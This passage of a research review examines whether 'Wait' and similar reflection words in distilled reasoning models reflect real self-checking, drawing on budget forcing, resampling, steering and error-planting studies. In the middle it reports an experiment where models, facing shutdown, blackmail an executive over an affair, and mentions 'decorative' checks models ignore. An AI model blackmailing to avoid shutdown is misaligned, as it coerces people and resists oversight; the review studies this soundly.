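That calculation is too harsh, because both runs used the same problems. In the most favourable case, the forced "Wait"s corrected two answers and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, both would help a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker if the forced "Wait"s also spoiled some answers. Correcting five and spoiling three would give the same net gain of two, and chance alone would do at least that well 36% of the time. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two training sets whose resulting models' scores differed by a single AIME problem, their 95% interval for the difference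 ran from −13 to +20 points, which gives a sense of the noise.

s1-32B's scores also varied between runs, even when it always picked its most probable next token, which should produce the same trace every time. Scores changed with the batch size, with how the model was split across processors, and when a stopped generation was continued. Some traces were identical for thousands of tokens, then differed in one token and ended in different answers. Budget forcing works by continuing generations, so a few answers could change for reasons unrelated to "Wait".

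The headline scores also benefit from the choice of how many "Wait"s to add. Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1-32B with budget forcing scores 56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH-500 and 59.6% on GPQA, but no single row of the table above contains all three. The 56.7% came from adding four "Wait"s, which gave a slightly lower MATH-500 score than adding none. The AIME 2024 curve flattened out at six "Wait"s, and blocking the end token too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

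The other columns give somewhat stronger evidence that adding "Wait" helps. On the two AIME exams together, s1-32B went from 23 right answers to 25, 26 and 28 as the number of "Wait"s grew. If it lost none of its original right answers, all five changes were gains, which would happen by chance once in 32 times if gains and losses were equally likely. Across all 758 questions, two "Wait"s added 11 right answers each for s1-32B and s1.1, although s1.1 gained nothing on either AIME exam. That is about 1.5 points, close to the lower end of what Kang and colleagues found for the reflections that models write unprompted after their first answer. Adding "Wait" most likely has a small positive effect, far smaller than the seven points that made the method famous.

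### Check, computation or rescue

Even a real gain wouldn't show that the model checked its work. "Wait" may have led it to find an error it would otherwise have left in place, but the gain could also come from extra computation. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more calculation before it has to answer, whatever the added words are. The gain could also come from continuing traces that ended too early. A student fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples may not have learned well when to stop, and then any push to continue would help.

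Muennighoff and colleagues tried other strings in place of "Wait", blocking the end token twice for each string. These results can help distinguish between the explanations.

| Text added, twice | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Right out of 728 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no forced continuation | 50.0% (15) | 93.0% (465) | 57.6% (114) | 594 |
| nothing, end token blocked | 50.0% (15) | 90.2% (451) | 55.1% (109) | 575 |
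| "Alternatively" | 50.0% (15) | 92.2% (461) | 59.6% (118) | 594 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% (15) | 93.0% (465) | 59.6% (118) | 598 |
| "Wait" | 53.3% (16) | 93.0% (465) | 59.6% (118) | 599 |

They conclude that "Wait" generally works best. It beat "Hmm" by one question out of 728, which is no evidence that the word itself is special. It beat "Alternatively", which introduces a new approach, by five questions, four of them on MATH-500. That difference is also small enough to be noise.

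The largest effect in the table is a loss: when Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end token and added nothing, the student got 19 fewer questions right than with no forced continuation. Even if as many as 60 answers changed between the two runs, that loss would be about two and a half standard errors from zero. Extra computation alone therefore does not seem to help s1-32B. However, they don't report how many tokens each string added, and a student forced to continue without a starting word may repeat itself. A fairer test of computation would use coherent text of the same length that contains no check.

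They also tried to change the length of the reasoning through the prompt, telling the student to think for either a short or a long time. Asking for longer thinking could increase both the length of the trace and the score, so the student can make some use of extra length without a forced "Wait". But its best AIME 2024 score with these prompts was 36.7%, far below the 50% it reached without them.

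Part of the apparent gain from "Wait" may come from stopping traces that would never have ended. The row without forced continuation has the same scores as a run in which Muennighoff and colleagues capped reasoning at about 30,000 tokens, so that a model stuck in an endless loop could still give its best guess. With the cap alone, s1-32B answered 465 MATH-500 questions and 114 GPQA questions correctly, compared with 463 and 112 without it. On the three benchmarks in the second table, adding two "Wait"s gained nine questions over the uncapped student and five over the capped one. If the "Wait" runs had the same cap, which seems likely, four of the nine came from stopping endless loops rather than from extending finished traces.

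The comparison with s1.1 fits the idea that "Wait" partly makes up for stopping too early. On AIME 2025, adding "Wait" four times raised s1-32B from 8 correct answers to 11. The same base model trained on R1's traces instead of Gemini's (s1.1) got 15 without forcing, and forcing then added nothing on either AIME exam. Perhaps s1.1 had already done whatever useful checking it could before it tried to stop. But forcing still helped it answer six more questions on GPQA and five more on MATH-500. A gain from continuing also does not rule out a real check. In the raspberry example, the model stopped too early and then found its mistake by checking.

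### Forcing models distilled from R1

s1-32B is an unusual student because it was trained on very little data, so the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models may respond differently. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) forced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and two further-trained versions of it to continue 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 times on AIME 2025, with up to 2,048 tokens per continuation. They rotated between "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" to keep the model from repeating one phrase endlessly.

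The two further-trained versions had both learned from the 7B model's own traces on a set of 10,000 problems. For the first, Qu and colleagues kept traces that led to right answers, a method known as STaR. For the second, they also measured whether each stretch of reasoning made progress. They cut a trace at various points, made the model answer at once, and compared its success rate before and after each stretch:

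$$\text{progress} = P(\text{right answer after the stretch}) - P(\text{right answer before it})$$

Suppose 8 of 20 forced answers are right before a "Wait" passage and 13 of 20 are right after it. The passage's progress is then 0.25, even if it never states an answer. Qu and colleagues kept each trace only up to the point where total progress was highest, so the model trained on passages that had brought it closer to the answer and not on later text that brought it no closer.

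The version trained on progress handled two, four and six continuations better than the other two models, but its accuracy dipped at eight. The STaR version got worse throughout. The same phrases therefore had different effects on models with the same origin, depending on what the models had learned to write next. This is hard to explain if the phrases work by themselves, or if extra tokens help regardless of their content. But the test has only 30 problems, and the differences are shown in a plot, with no error estimates in the text. In a parallel test on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a distilled model later trained with RL, the original and two further-trained versions all responded to forcing in much the same way.

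Qu and colleagues mostly judge these runs by a measure called normalized regret, which can make forcing look more useful than it is. If $a(c)$ is accuracy when the model has to answer after $c$ tokens, the regret at a budget of $C$ tokens is the average shortfall from perfect accuracy up to that point:

$$R(C) = \frac{1}{C}\int_0^C \bigl(1 - a(c)\bigr)\,dc$$

Suppose a hypothetical model's accuracy averages 40% over its first 16,384 tokens and reaches 50% by the end of them. Its regret is 0.60. If the model is then forced to continue to 32,768 tokens and its accuracy stays at 50%, its regret still falls to 0.55, because the less accurate early part of the trace now counts for less. Regret can therefore fall even when forced reflections do nothing, so the plain accuracy results are better evidence of whether they help.

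The same caution applies to Qu and colleagues' comparison of two DeepScaleR checkpoints. The model's developers trained it with RL under a limit of 8,000 tokens, then 16,000. When Qu and colleagues used budget forcing to extend the earlier checkpoint to the longer budget, its regret was similar to the later checkpoint's. This could be rescue, since training under a tight limit encourages a model to stop early, but the earlier checkpoint already had an advantage in regret from its shorter budget.

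### When a trace already has many "Wait"s

Forced continuation adds words the model did not choose. Qu and colleagues also looked at cases where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote "Wait" on its own. They collected four traces for each AIME 2024 problem and for each of 40 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions. They split every trace into episodes at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But let me double-check", ignoring episodes of fewer than three steps. Then they cut the traces off after different numbers of episodes and told the model that its time was up and it should answer from what it had.

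In Omni-MATH traces with 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose steadily as the model kept more of them. In traces with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy did not rise with each additional episode and sometimes fell. Each curve follows the same traces throughout, so the flat one can't come from comparing easy problems with hard ones. But the longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, so the result shows only that more reflection stops improving accuracy on problems the model can't readily solve, as in Kang and colleagues' AIME 2025 results.

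The episodes in these long traces are also short. Qu and colleagues capped each trace at 8,192 tokens, so one with 41 episodes averaged at most 200 tokens per episode. That is enough to recheck a sum, but hardly enough to carry out a new approach to an olympiad problem. Another "Wait" in such a trace may just interrupt one more attempt before it makes progress.

Qu and colleagues also had the model produce up to eight immediate answers from the same cut-off points and took the most common one. In the traces with 41 to 45 episodes, this vote did much better than letting the model continue reasoning. The model had apparently written enough by then to make the right answer likely, but its further episodes failed to settle on it. Even when forced reflection brings a gain, comparing it only with stopping is therefore too generous, because spending the same number of tokens on several short answers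 and a vote may gain more.

### "Wait" against "Next"

Budget forcing adds a word, more tokens and a second chance at the answer at the same time, and none of the strings that Muennighoff and colleagues tried was neutral. Kou and colleagues designed a test that separates the effect of the word from the rest. They cut traces off after a correct step that the model had not gone on to revise, inserted either "Wait," or a neutral "Next," and let the model continue. In the trace about multiples of 3 and 5, for example, the inserted word could follow "There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100", which is true.

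They used 300 such places with four continuations for each inserted word. Other versions of the test had "Hold on,", "Hmm,", "Okay," or no insertion. A separate language model then judged whether the next three sentences revised the step, without seeing which word had opened them. The main result is the difference in risk,

$$\text{RD} = P(\text{revise} \mid \text{"Wait,"}) - P(\text{revise} \mid \text{"Next,"})$$

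which isolates what "Wait" adds beyond a new sentence opening and the text that follows it. A positive value would mean that the word can trigger a revision where the model had no plans for one. Kou and colleagues also recorded how often a revision after "Wait," replaced the correct value with a wrong one, which is the harm a forced reflection can do. In a companion test they deleted markers that the model had written itself. A word that changes the outcome both when they add it and when they remove it is what they call an operator, and a word that does neither is a ritual.

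In the base model, inserting "Wait," did not produce detectably more revisions than inserting "Next,". The result held when the test was repeated at 150 places in the base model's own traces, to check that unfamiliar text was not the reason. OLMo-3, the main base model in the study, already writes "wait" often, so a model can use the word freely without the word making it reconsider. The word may prompt reconsideration only where the model is already uncertain, and this test deliberately uses places where it showed no uncertainty.

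Kou and colleagues' main judge was wrong about the trend in revisions over a zero-RL run. It labeled 26.0% of the base model's sentences as revisions, while human experts labeled 1.3%. If the same judge scored the insertion test, false positives in both groups could have hidden a small difference between them.

How far the result applies to distilled models depends on which OLMo-3 model it refers to. The base and RL-Zero models were not fine-tuned on reasoning traces, but the OLMo-3 Think models were, followed by preference tuning and RL. The checkpoints that Kou and colleagues use as a control are the closest to distilled models, because they were fine-tuned on reasoning traces without RL.

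The insertion test can only show that a forced "Wait" does harm or has no effect, whichever model is tested. The test interrupts only correct steps, where there is no error to catch. To show that the word helps, researchers would also have to insert "Wait," and "Next," after wrong steps and compare how often each leads to the right answer.

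## What does resampling single sentences show?

Forcing or suppressing a "Wait" pushes the model towards wording it might not have produced otherwise, so any change in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar text. Resampling is less intrusive because the model generates every alternative itself. Researchers cut a trace just before a sentence and have the model write the rest again many times. Each new continuation, called a rollout, runs to a final answer.

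Suppose researchers cut the invented trace just before "Hmm, but 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5" and had the model continue from there 100 times. If 90 continuations still ended with 46, the model would usually have found the double counting anyway, and the original sentence made little difference. If only 20 did, the answer largely depended on that sentence.

### How far a sentence moves the answer

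Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose 10 problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each of these, they kept one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 rollouts from every sentence.

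To score a sentence $S_i$, they compare two groups of rollouts. In one group the model keeps $S_i$ and continues from there. In the other it starts again from the same place and writes a new sentence, $T_i$. Often $T_i$ is just a rewording of $S_i$, which tells us nothing about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore turn both sentences into vectors with a small language model and compute their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two sentences mean much the same. They keep only the rollouts where the similarity is below 0.8, the median for all such pairs. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

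$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

where $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the model keeps the sentence, $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer when it writes another, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

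$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q] = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

A sentence can get a high importance score by making the right answer either more or less likely. Suppose 80% of rollouts with the sentence end in the right answer and 20% in one particular wrong answer, while without the sentence the shares are 40% and 60%. The importance is then $0.4\log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6\log(0.6/0.2) \approx 0.38$. If the sentence instead cut accuracy from 80% to 40%, its importance would be 0.33, almost as high. A sentence that doesn't change the shares scores 0.

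Because the filter compares sentences by meaning, a replacement that drops "Hmm" but still points out the double counting would probably count as the same sentence. The measure therefore gives evidence about the content of a reflection but little about its opening word.

The scores are also noisy. With 100 rollouts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If only ten replacements differ enough in meaning, this rises to 16 points, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on so few rollouts are unreliable. Noise probably doesn't explain their main result, because it tends to increase the measured divergence. The increase should be largest for calculations, which the model usually rewrites in nearly the same way, but calculations still scored low.

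### Doubts and plans rank above calculations

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. The examples below are from one of the traces, except for the last.

| Category | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | restating the question | 2.4% |
| Plan generation | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." | 15.5% |
| Fact retrieval | "Each digit represents a power of 16." | 20.1% |
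| Active computation | "So, 6×65536=393216" | 32.7% |
| Uncertainty management | "Wait, is that always the case?" | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | "That's five digits in total." | about 15%, with self checking |
| Self checking | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | (included above) |
| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is …" | 0.7% |

Plan generation and uncertainty management, the category that includes backtracking, had higher average counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation. The researchers repeated the experiment on the same ten problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the same two categories scored higher. In both distilled models, then, sentences that express doubt or change course affect the answer more, on average, than sentences that do arithmetic.

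An older measure, forced-answer importance, instead ranks active computation highest. Bogdan and colleagues compute it by interrupting the model after each sentence, appending "Therefore, the final answer is", and collecting 100 immediate answers. They then compare the answers from just before and just after each sentence. A decision to try another method doesn't change the immediate answer, because the model hasn't carried out the method yet. The answer changes only with the later calculations, though these may have been bound to follow once the model had chosen the method. Resampling attributes the effect to the decision because it lets the model finish its reasoning before answering.

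However, when the researchers resampled an uncertainty management sentence, the model usually replaced it with another of the same kind. The category's high scores therefore mostly measure the difference between one doubt and another, and are less informative about what would happen if the model had no doubts at all. In the invented trace, doubting whether 15 appears twice leads to the right answer, while doubting whether 100 is below 100 does not help. A large difference between those two would give both sentences a high score.

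Self-checking sentences, the closest equivalent to self-verification in the strict sense, scored low on counterfactual importance and mostly came in the second half of the traces. So *Thought Anchors* supports the claim that changes of direction matter, but gives little evidence that routine checks do.

### A turning point in one trace

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The distilled model first reasons that each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, so the answer should be 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits.

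The model writes "Wait, is that always the case?" in sentence 9, answers yes, and states 20 again. In sentence 12 it writes "But wait" and suggests converting the number or looking for a leading zero, which is where the error lies. Sentence 13 proposes calculating the decimal value and counting its bits. The model then calculates 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and arrives at 19.

Accuracy across the rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply with sentence 13, the most important sentence in the trace. The researchers show the exact accuracies only in a plot, but their other data gives a rough scale. The model solves this problem between 25% and 75% of the time from a fresh start, and all the rollouts reach the right answer after sentence 73.

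They also print five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to 19, and one of those also proposed converting to decimal. One of the three that failed was a plan to convert the first few digits to binary. All five followed the same "But wait", so the answer depended on which method the model tried next, not on the doubt alone.

The doubt may still have contributed. A language model draws on earlier text through attention, and Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time to see which later sentences changed. Blocking attention to sentence 12 had particularly strong effects on sentence 43, where the model reports that the new method gives 19, and on sentence 66, where it works out that leading zeros don't count. Blocking attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so this is weaker evidence than the rollouts. But it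 suggests that the model used the earlier doubt when it reconciled the two answers.

In another trace, doubts strongly affected the text but did not produce the right answer. The problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counts 187 fours and 98 eights, then writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." The researchers measured the effect of this sentence by comparing how often each later sentence, or a close match, appeared with and without the doubt. The doubt raised the probability of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points each.

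One of the five again began with "Wait" and went back to the 4s in the hundreds place, which the model had already counted correctly. The mistake was in the units place, where the model had counted 48 fours instead of 49, and the trace ended in a wrong answer. These markers made the model check more, but the checking didn't fix the error.

### Ideas that come back

Replacing one sentence may not remove the idea in it. If the model would have noticed the double counting two sentences later anyway, the original sentence gets a low score even though the idea was essential. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea is gone.

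Resilience is the number of times an idea reappears after the sentence expressing it is removed. The method regenerates the trace from that sentence onward, then finds the closest match to the sentence in the new text. If the match is similar enough, the method regenerates the trace from there, and it repeats these steps until no match is similar enough. A resilience of 4 means that the idea reappeared four times before it disappeared.

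They then define a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It uses only the rollouts in which the idea never reappears:

$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\; T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The condition now covers every sentence $T_j$ from position $i$ onwards, where the earlier formula covered only the immediate replacement.

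The stricter measure changed the ranking of sentence types, but in a setting very different from mathematics. Macar and colleagues gave four reasoning models a fictional company's emails, from which each model learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The models were a 32B Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, a large Llama-based Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1-0528. At least the last of these is RL-trained rather than distilled. For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.

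On the original measure, all sentence types had roughly equal importance. On the stricter one, planning sentences stood out, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). The self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove, surviving about one to four rounds. The result strengthens the case that plans matter, but the experiment had no categories for backtracking or self-checking, so it doesn't show whether sentences expressing doubt would keep their high rank.

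When a model reflects repeatedly, each check could look nearly useless if researchers remove it alone. If a model has five chances to notice an error and catches it 40% of the time at each, it finds the error in $1 - 0.6^5 = 92\%$ of cases. With four chances, it still finds the error in $1 - 0.6^4 = 87\%$ of cases, but with none it would never find it. In practice, the loss from removing all checks may be smaller, since accuracy fell only slightly when Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks.

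The stricter measure is also hard to interpret for corrections. In the invented problem, most rollouts that never identify the double counting end with 52. Selecting them comes close to selecting wrong answers, so the sentence about 15 would score high almost automatically. A high score would confirm that the model needs to account for the overlap, but not that it needs a reflection to do so, because a rollout that avoided double counting from the start might never mention the overlap as a mistake.

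### Doubts the model writes and doubts others insert

Macar and colleagues also directly tested whether inserted text is a fair substitute for the model's own. In the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing one, they added sentences that expressed doubt, a pause or a question, such as "Wait, let me think about this more carefully." These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts. For comparison, they sampled several next sentences from the model at the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning.

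The inserted sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences sampled from the model had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behavior. This is probably because a doubt the model writes in context is about something specific, while a stock phrase is easy to ignore. If the same is true in mathematics, experiments that insert only the word "Wait" underestimate the effect of natural reflection.

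This may not be true of mathematics, though. In an appendix on MATH problems that doesn't name the model, Macar and colleagues looked at the text immediately around each added sentence. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on that text in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for sampled ones. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect more often than sampled ones (24.5% against 11.4%). The researchers suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on context. Their experiments therefore give no general reason to dismiss the small effects of forced reflection on mathematics problems.

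A separate experiment in *Thought Branches* examined a distilled model's own use of "Wait". Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with the hint than in those without it. The model's use of the word therefore varies with the situation, unlike a fixed habit copied from the teacher. The researchers suggest that the hint influences when the model backtracks, but the count alone can't show this, since the hint could affect the answer and the vocabulary separately.

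### Steps that seem to do nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) report the most sceptical results in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. They change the numbers in one step (a single sentence) of a finished trace and see whether the model becomes less confident in its original answer, without letting it continue writing.

A check can be redundant and still be something the model uses. If a calculation and a later check both lead to 46, spoiling the check alone won't change the answer, because the calculation still supports it. Zhao and colleagues therefore test each step twice, once after the intact earlier text and once after earlier text with altered numbers. The True Thinking Score is the average of the two effects:

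$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')\big| + \big|P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')\big|\Big)$$

Here $y^*$ is the answer the model gives after the full trace, $s$ is the step and $C$ is the text before it. In the versions with a prime, the researchers shift the numbers by up to 3. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it. To get each probability, they stop the model right after the step and ask for its final answer.

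Suppose spoiling a check lowers the model's confidence in the answer 46 from 98% to 97% when the earlier text is intact, and from 60% to 5% when the earlier text is corrupted. The score is the average of the two drops, $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 0.55) = 0.28$. A test with intact text alone would have missed almost all of the effect. Zhao and colleagues call a step with a high score "true thinking" and one with a score near zero "decorative".

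Steps in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on AIME problems scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. Low scores were also common on easier datasets. High-scoring steps appeared throughout the traces, but more often towards the end.

Some self-verification steps scored close to zero. In one trace, the model finds that the side of an octagon is about 4.142 inches, writes "Wait", recalculates with more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005. About 12% of the 7B model's self-verification steps and 21% of those in OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B also scored below 0.005.

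These percentages don't show that checks are more decorative than other steps, because most steps of any kind have low scores. A fair comparison would need the share of ordinary steps that score below 0.005. But that cut-off is strict. In a follow-up test on the Nemotron model, steps that scored below 0.03 seemed to behave much like steps that scored zero, so the share of checks that do very little could be well above 12% or 21%.

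### Making the model use an ignored check

Zhao and colleagues then looked for a difference inside the model between steps it relies on and steps it doesn't rely on. As the model reads each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They averaged the hidden states of steps that scored at least 0.9, did the same for steps that scored zero, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the result to the hidden states of another step, a technique called steering, should make the model rely on that step more.

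To test it, they picked cases where the model answered correctly even though a step contained altered numbers, which meant it was ignoring that step. If steering makes the model use the step, the answer should become wrong. In the 7B Qwen student, it did in 50% to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 4% for a random vector of the same size. The effect was weaker in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at 14% to 38%. These results are for each model's best layer, but in the Qwen student the gap over the random vector is too large for the choice of layer to explain. The score seems to reflect something real about how that model processes a step.

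They used the same method on decorative checks. They altered the numbers before a final check so that the model gave a wrong answer even though the check was correct. Steering the model towards the check restored the right answer in up to 52% of cases. Those checks contained enough information to correct the answer, but the model had not been using it.

Some of that 52% may come from disturbing the model rather than making it use the check. In another test, where steering was meant to make the model ignore a misleading step, a random vector also corrected 21% to 30% of the 7B Qwen model's wrong answers. The researchers also created the conflict themselves, making the model choose between a long derivation with altered numbers and a short check that disagreed with it. Such conflicts seldom arise in text the model writes itself.

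### How doubts can matter when most checks do not

Much of the apparent conflict between the results of *Thought Anchors* and *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* comes from how they measure importance. The True Thinking Score relies on immediate answers. Forcing an answer right after the model proposes converting 66666 to decimal misses the turning point, as Bogdan and colleagues found, because the model has not converted anything yet. The score would therefore probably count the proposal as decorative. It can show whether the model uses the content of a check when it answers at once, but not whether a doubt leads the model towards a better method, which is how backtracking would mostly have to work.

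The studies also define the relevant sentences differently. Bogdan and colleagues found that uncertainty management sentences had high importance and self-checking sentences had low importance. Many of the steps that Zhao and colleagues describe as decorative verification, such as the octagon recalculation, resemble self-checking. The two studies largely agree on routine checks.

A high average for uncertainty management doesn't mean that most sentences in the category matter. A typical trace of 144 sentences contains about 20 from this category. If 18 of them have an importance of 0.01 and two have an importance of 0.5, the average is 0.059. If every calculation in the trace scores 0.03, uncertainty-management sentences are on average nearly twice as important as calculations, even though 90% of them score lower than any calculation. Such a skewed distribution would also fit the finding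 by Kang and colleagues that most reflections leave the answer unchanged.

The choice of problems also widens the gap. A sentence can add at most 5 points of accuracy if the model would reach the right answer 95% of the time without it, but it can add 50 points if the model would succeed half the time. Bogdan and colleagues deliberately chose problems of the second kind. They also left out the part of each trace after more than 98% of rollouts agreed on an answer, which is where many confirmatory reflections occur. Their averages therefore describe doubts raised while the outcome was still open, and would be lower for a typical trace on a typical problem.

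These averages don't show that doubts improve accuracy. Half the traces in *Thought Anchors* end in wrong answers, and a doubt that makes the model abandon a right answer also scores high. Bogdan and colleagues say they did not formally examine error correction. That would require a signed version of the measure, showing how many points of accuracy each doubt adds or removes.

The labels are another weak point, because GPT-4o assigned them and the boundary between plan generation and uncertainty management is vague. Its instructions put "proposing alternative plans" under uncertainty management, yet it labelled sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can", as plan generation. Had it chosen uncertainty management, the most important sentence in that trace would have counted as an expression of doubt. Uncertainty management also includes filler, such as the "Hmm,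 let's see" near the start of the same trace.

Testing more problems would help with all of this, but resampling takes a lot of compute. Twenty traces of 144 sentences, with 100 rollouts per sentence, require about 288,000 continuations. If these average half the length of a full trace, covering just ten problems takes roughly 600 million generated tokens. Macar and colleagues call the compute required the main limitation of the approach and suggest concentrating rollouts on the most informative positions.

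## Do the phrases track errors that the model has registered internally?

Resampling can show that an expression of doubt changed the answer, but not whether anything was wrong at that point. If "wait" were only a habit copied from the teacher, a student would write it equally often after correct and mistaken steps. Kou and colleagues tested this by planting mistakes.

### Planting an error

Each problem had two versions of the start of a solution, one with only correct steps and the other identical except for one arithmetic error. In the problem about multiples of 3 and 5, the correct version might contain "99 ÷ 3 = 33" and the altered one "99 ÷ 3 = 31". The model continued both versions, and a simple text search recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences.

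The hit rate is the share of altered texts after which the model writes a marker, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for clean texts. The OLMo-3 base model, whose mid-training data included thinking traces, wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the altered texts and 19.9% of the clean ones.

The hit rate alone would be misleading, because a model that wrote "wait" after every sentence would score 100%. Kou and colleagues therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, which separate how well the marker distinguishes errors from how freely the model writes it:

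$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\big]$$

Here HR is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The sensitivity $d'$ is 0 if errors make no difference to the marker, however common it is. The criterion $c$ is positive if the model is sparing with the marker and negative if it writes it freely. For "wait" in the base model,

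$$d' = -0.073 - (-0.845) \approx 0.77, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.073 - 0.845) \approx 0.46$$

So the word's appearance is related to whether the text was altered, but only modestly. Given one altered and one clean text, a detector with this sensitivity would pick out the altered one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Kou and colleagues did not run this test on the R1-Distill models. The closest equivalents are two OLMo-3 Think checkpoints that had been fine-tuned on reasoning traces and preference-tuned, but not yet trained with RL. Percentages without a decimal in this table are calculated from $d'$ and $c$.

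| Model | Markers counted | Marker after an error | Marker after correct steps | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | "wait" only | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-3 7B base | any | 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think, before RL | any | 71% | 39% | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think, before RL | any | 75% | 39% | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| OLMo-3 7B after zero-RL | any | 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |

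The 7B Think model's 0.82 should be compared with the base model's 0.57, since both count any marker. That count probably overstates false alarms because it includes "but", "however" and "actually", which often appear in mathematical writing without expressing doubt. The gain of 0.25 is larger than the uncertainty in most of the study's estimates (about ±0.13), although the two models also had different prompts. Later RL raised the 7B Think model's figure to 1.02 and lowered the 32B Think model's to 0.86. A model's markers can evidently track errors without RL, as one would expect if imitation teaches the model both the words and some of the conditions under which the teacher writes them.

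Even markers that track errors would mostly follow correct steps if errors are rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 steps contain an error. The 7B Think model would write a marker after about 36 of those 50 and about 370 of the 950 correct steps, so only 9% of its markers would follow an error. Kang and colleagues' finding that more than 90% of reflections are confirmatory is therefore compatible with markers that track errors.

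The test may overstate how well the models catch their own errors, because it uses planted mistakes. A model that would have written 33 can easily detect a planted 31. It should be worse at catching its own mistakes, because it gave those steps enough probability to generate them.

Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," or "Next," after correct steps, and the result depended on how they counted revisions. When they searched for a changed value, "Wait," had no more effect than "Next,". But according to their main judge, the 7B Think model, before RL, revised a correct step in 12.2% of cases after "Wait," and 3.8% after "Next,", compared with 11.7% and 5.0% for the OLMo-3 base model. Neither measure is reliable. A second language model confirmed only 5 of 50 value changes that the search had flagged, and the judge caught only 27% of the revisions that human experts identified. The search's failure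 to find an effect is therefore not evidence that "Wait," does nothing.

### Markers and wrong answers

In ordinary use, reflection markers are associated with wrong answers. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the probability the model gave to each possible first word of a new paragraph in a trace. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Wait" averaged 25.75% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.40% in those that ended in a right one. "Alternatively" averaged 8.98% and 3.74% respectively, and "But" 7.23% and 3.74%. "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern, with 1.60% in wrong traces and 4.14% in right ones. In the 7B and 14B models of the same family, nearly the same words were associated with wrong answers and with right ones.

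The student writes "Wait" more in failing traces, and this may be because it has registered that something is wrong. Difficulty alone could also explain the whole pattern, since hard problems produce both hesitant traces and wrong answers, and Hwang and colleagues pooled problems ranging from MATH-500 to AIME 2024. To rule out difficulty, they would have to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

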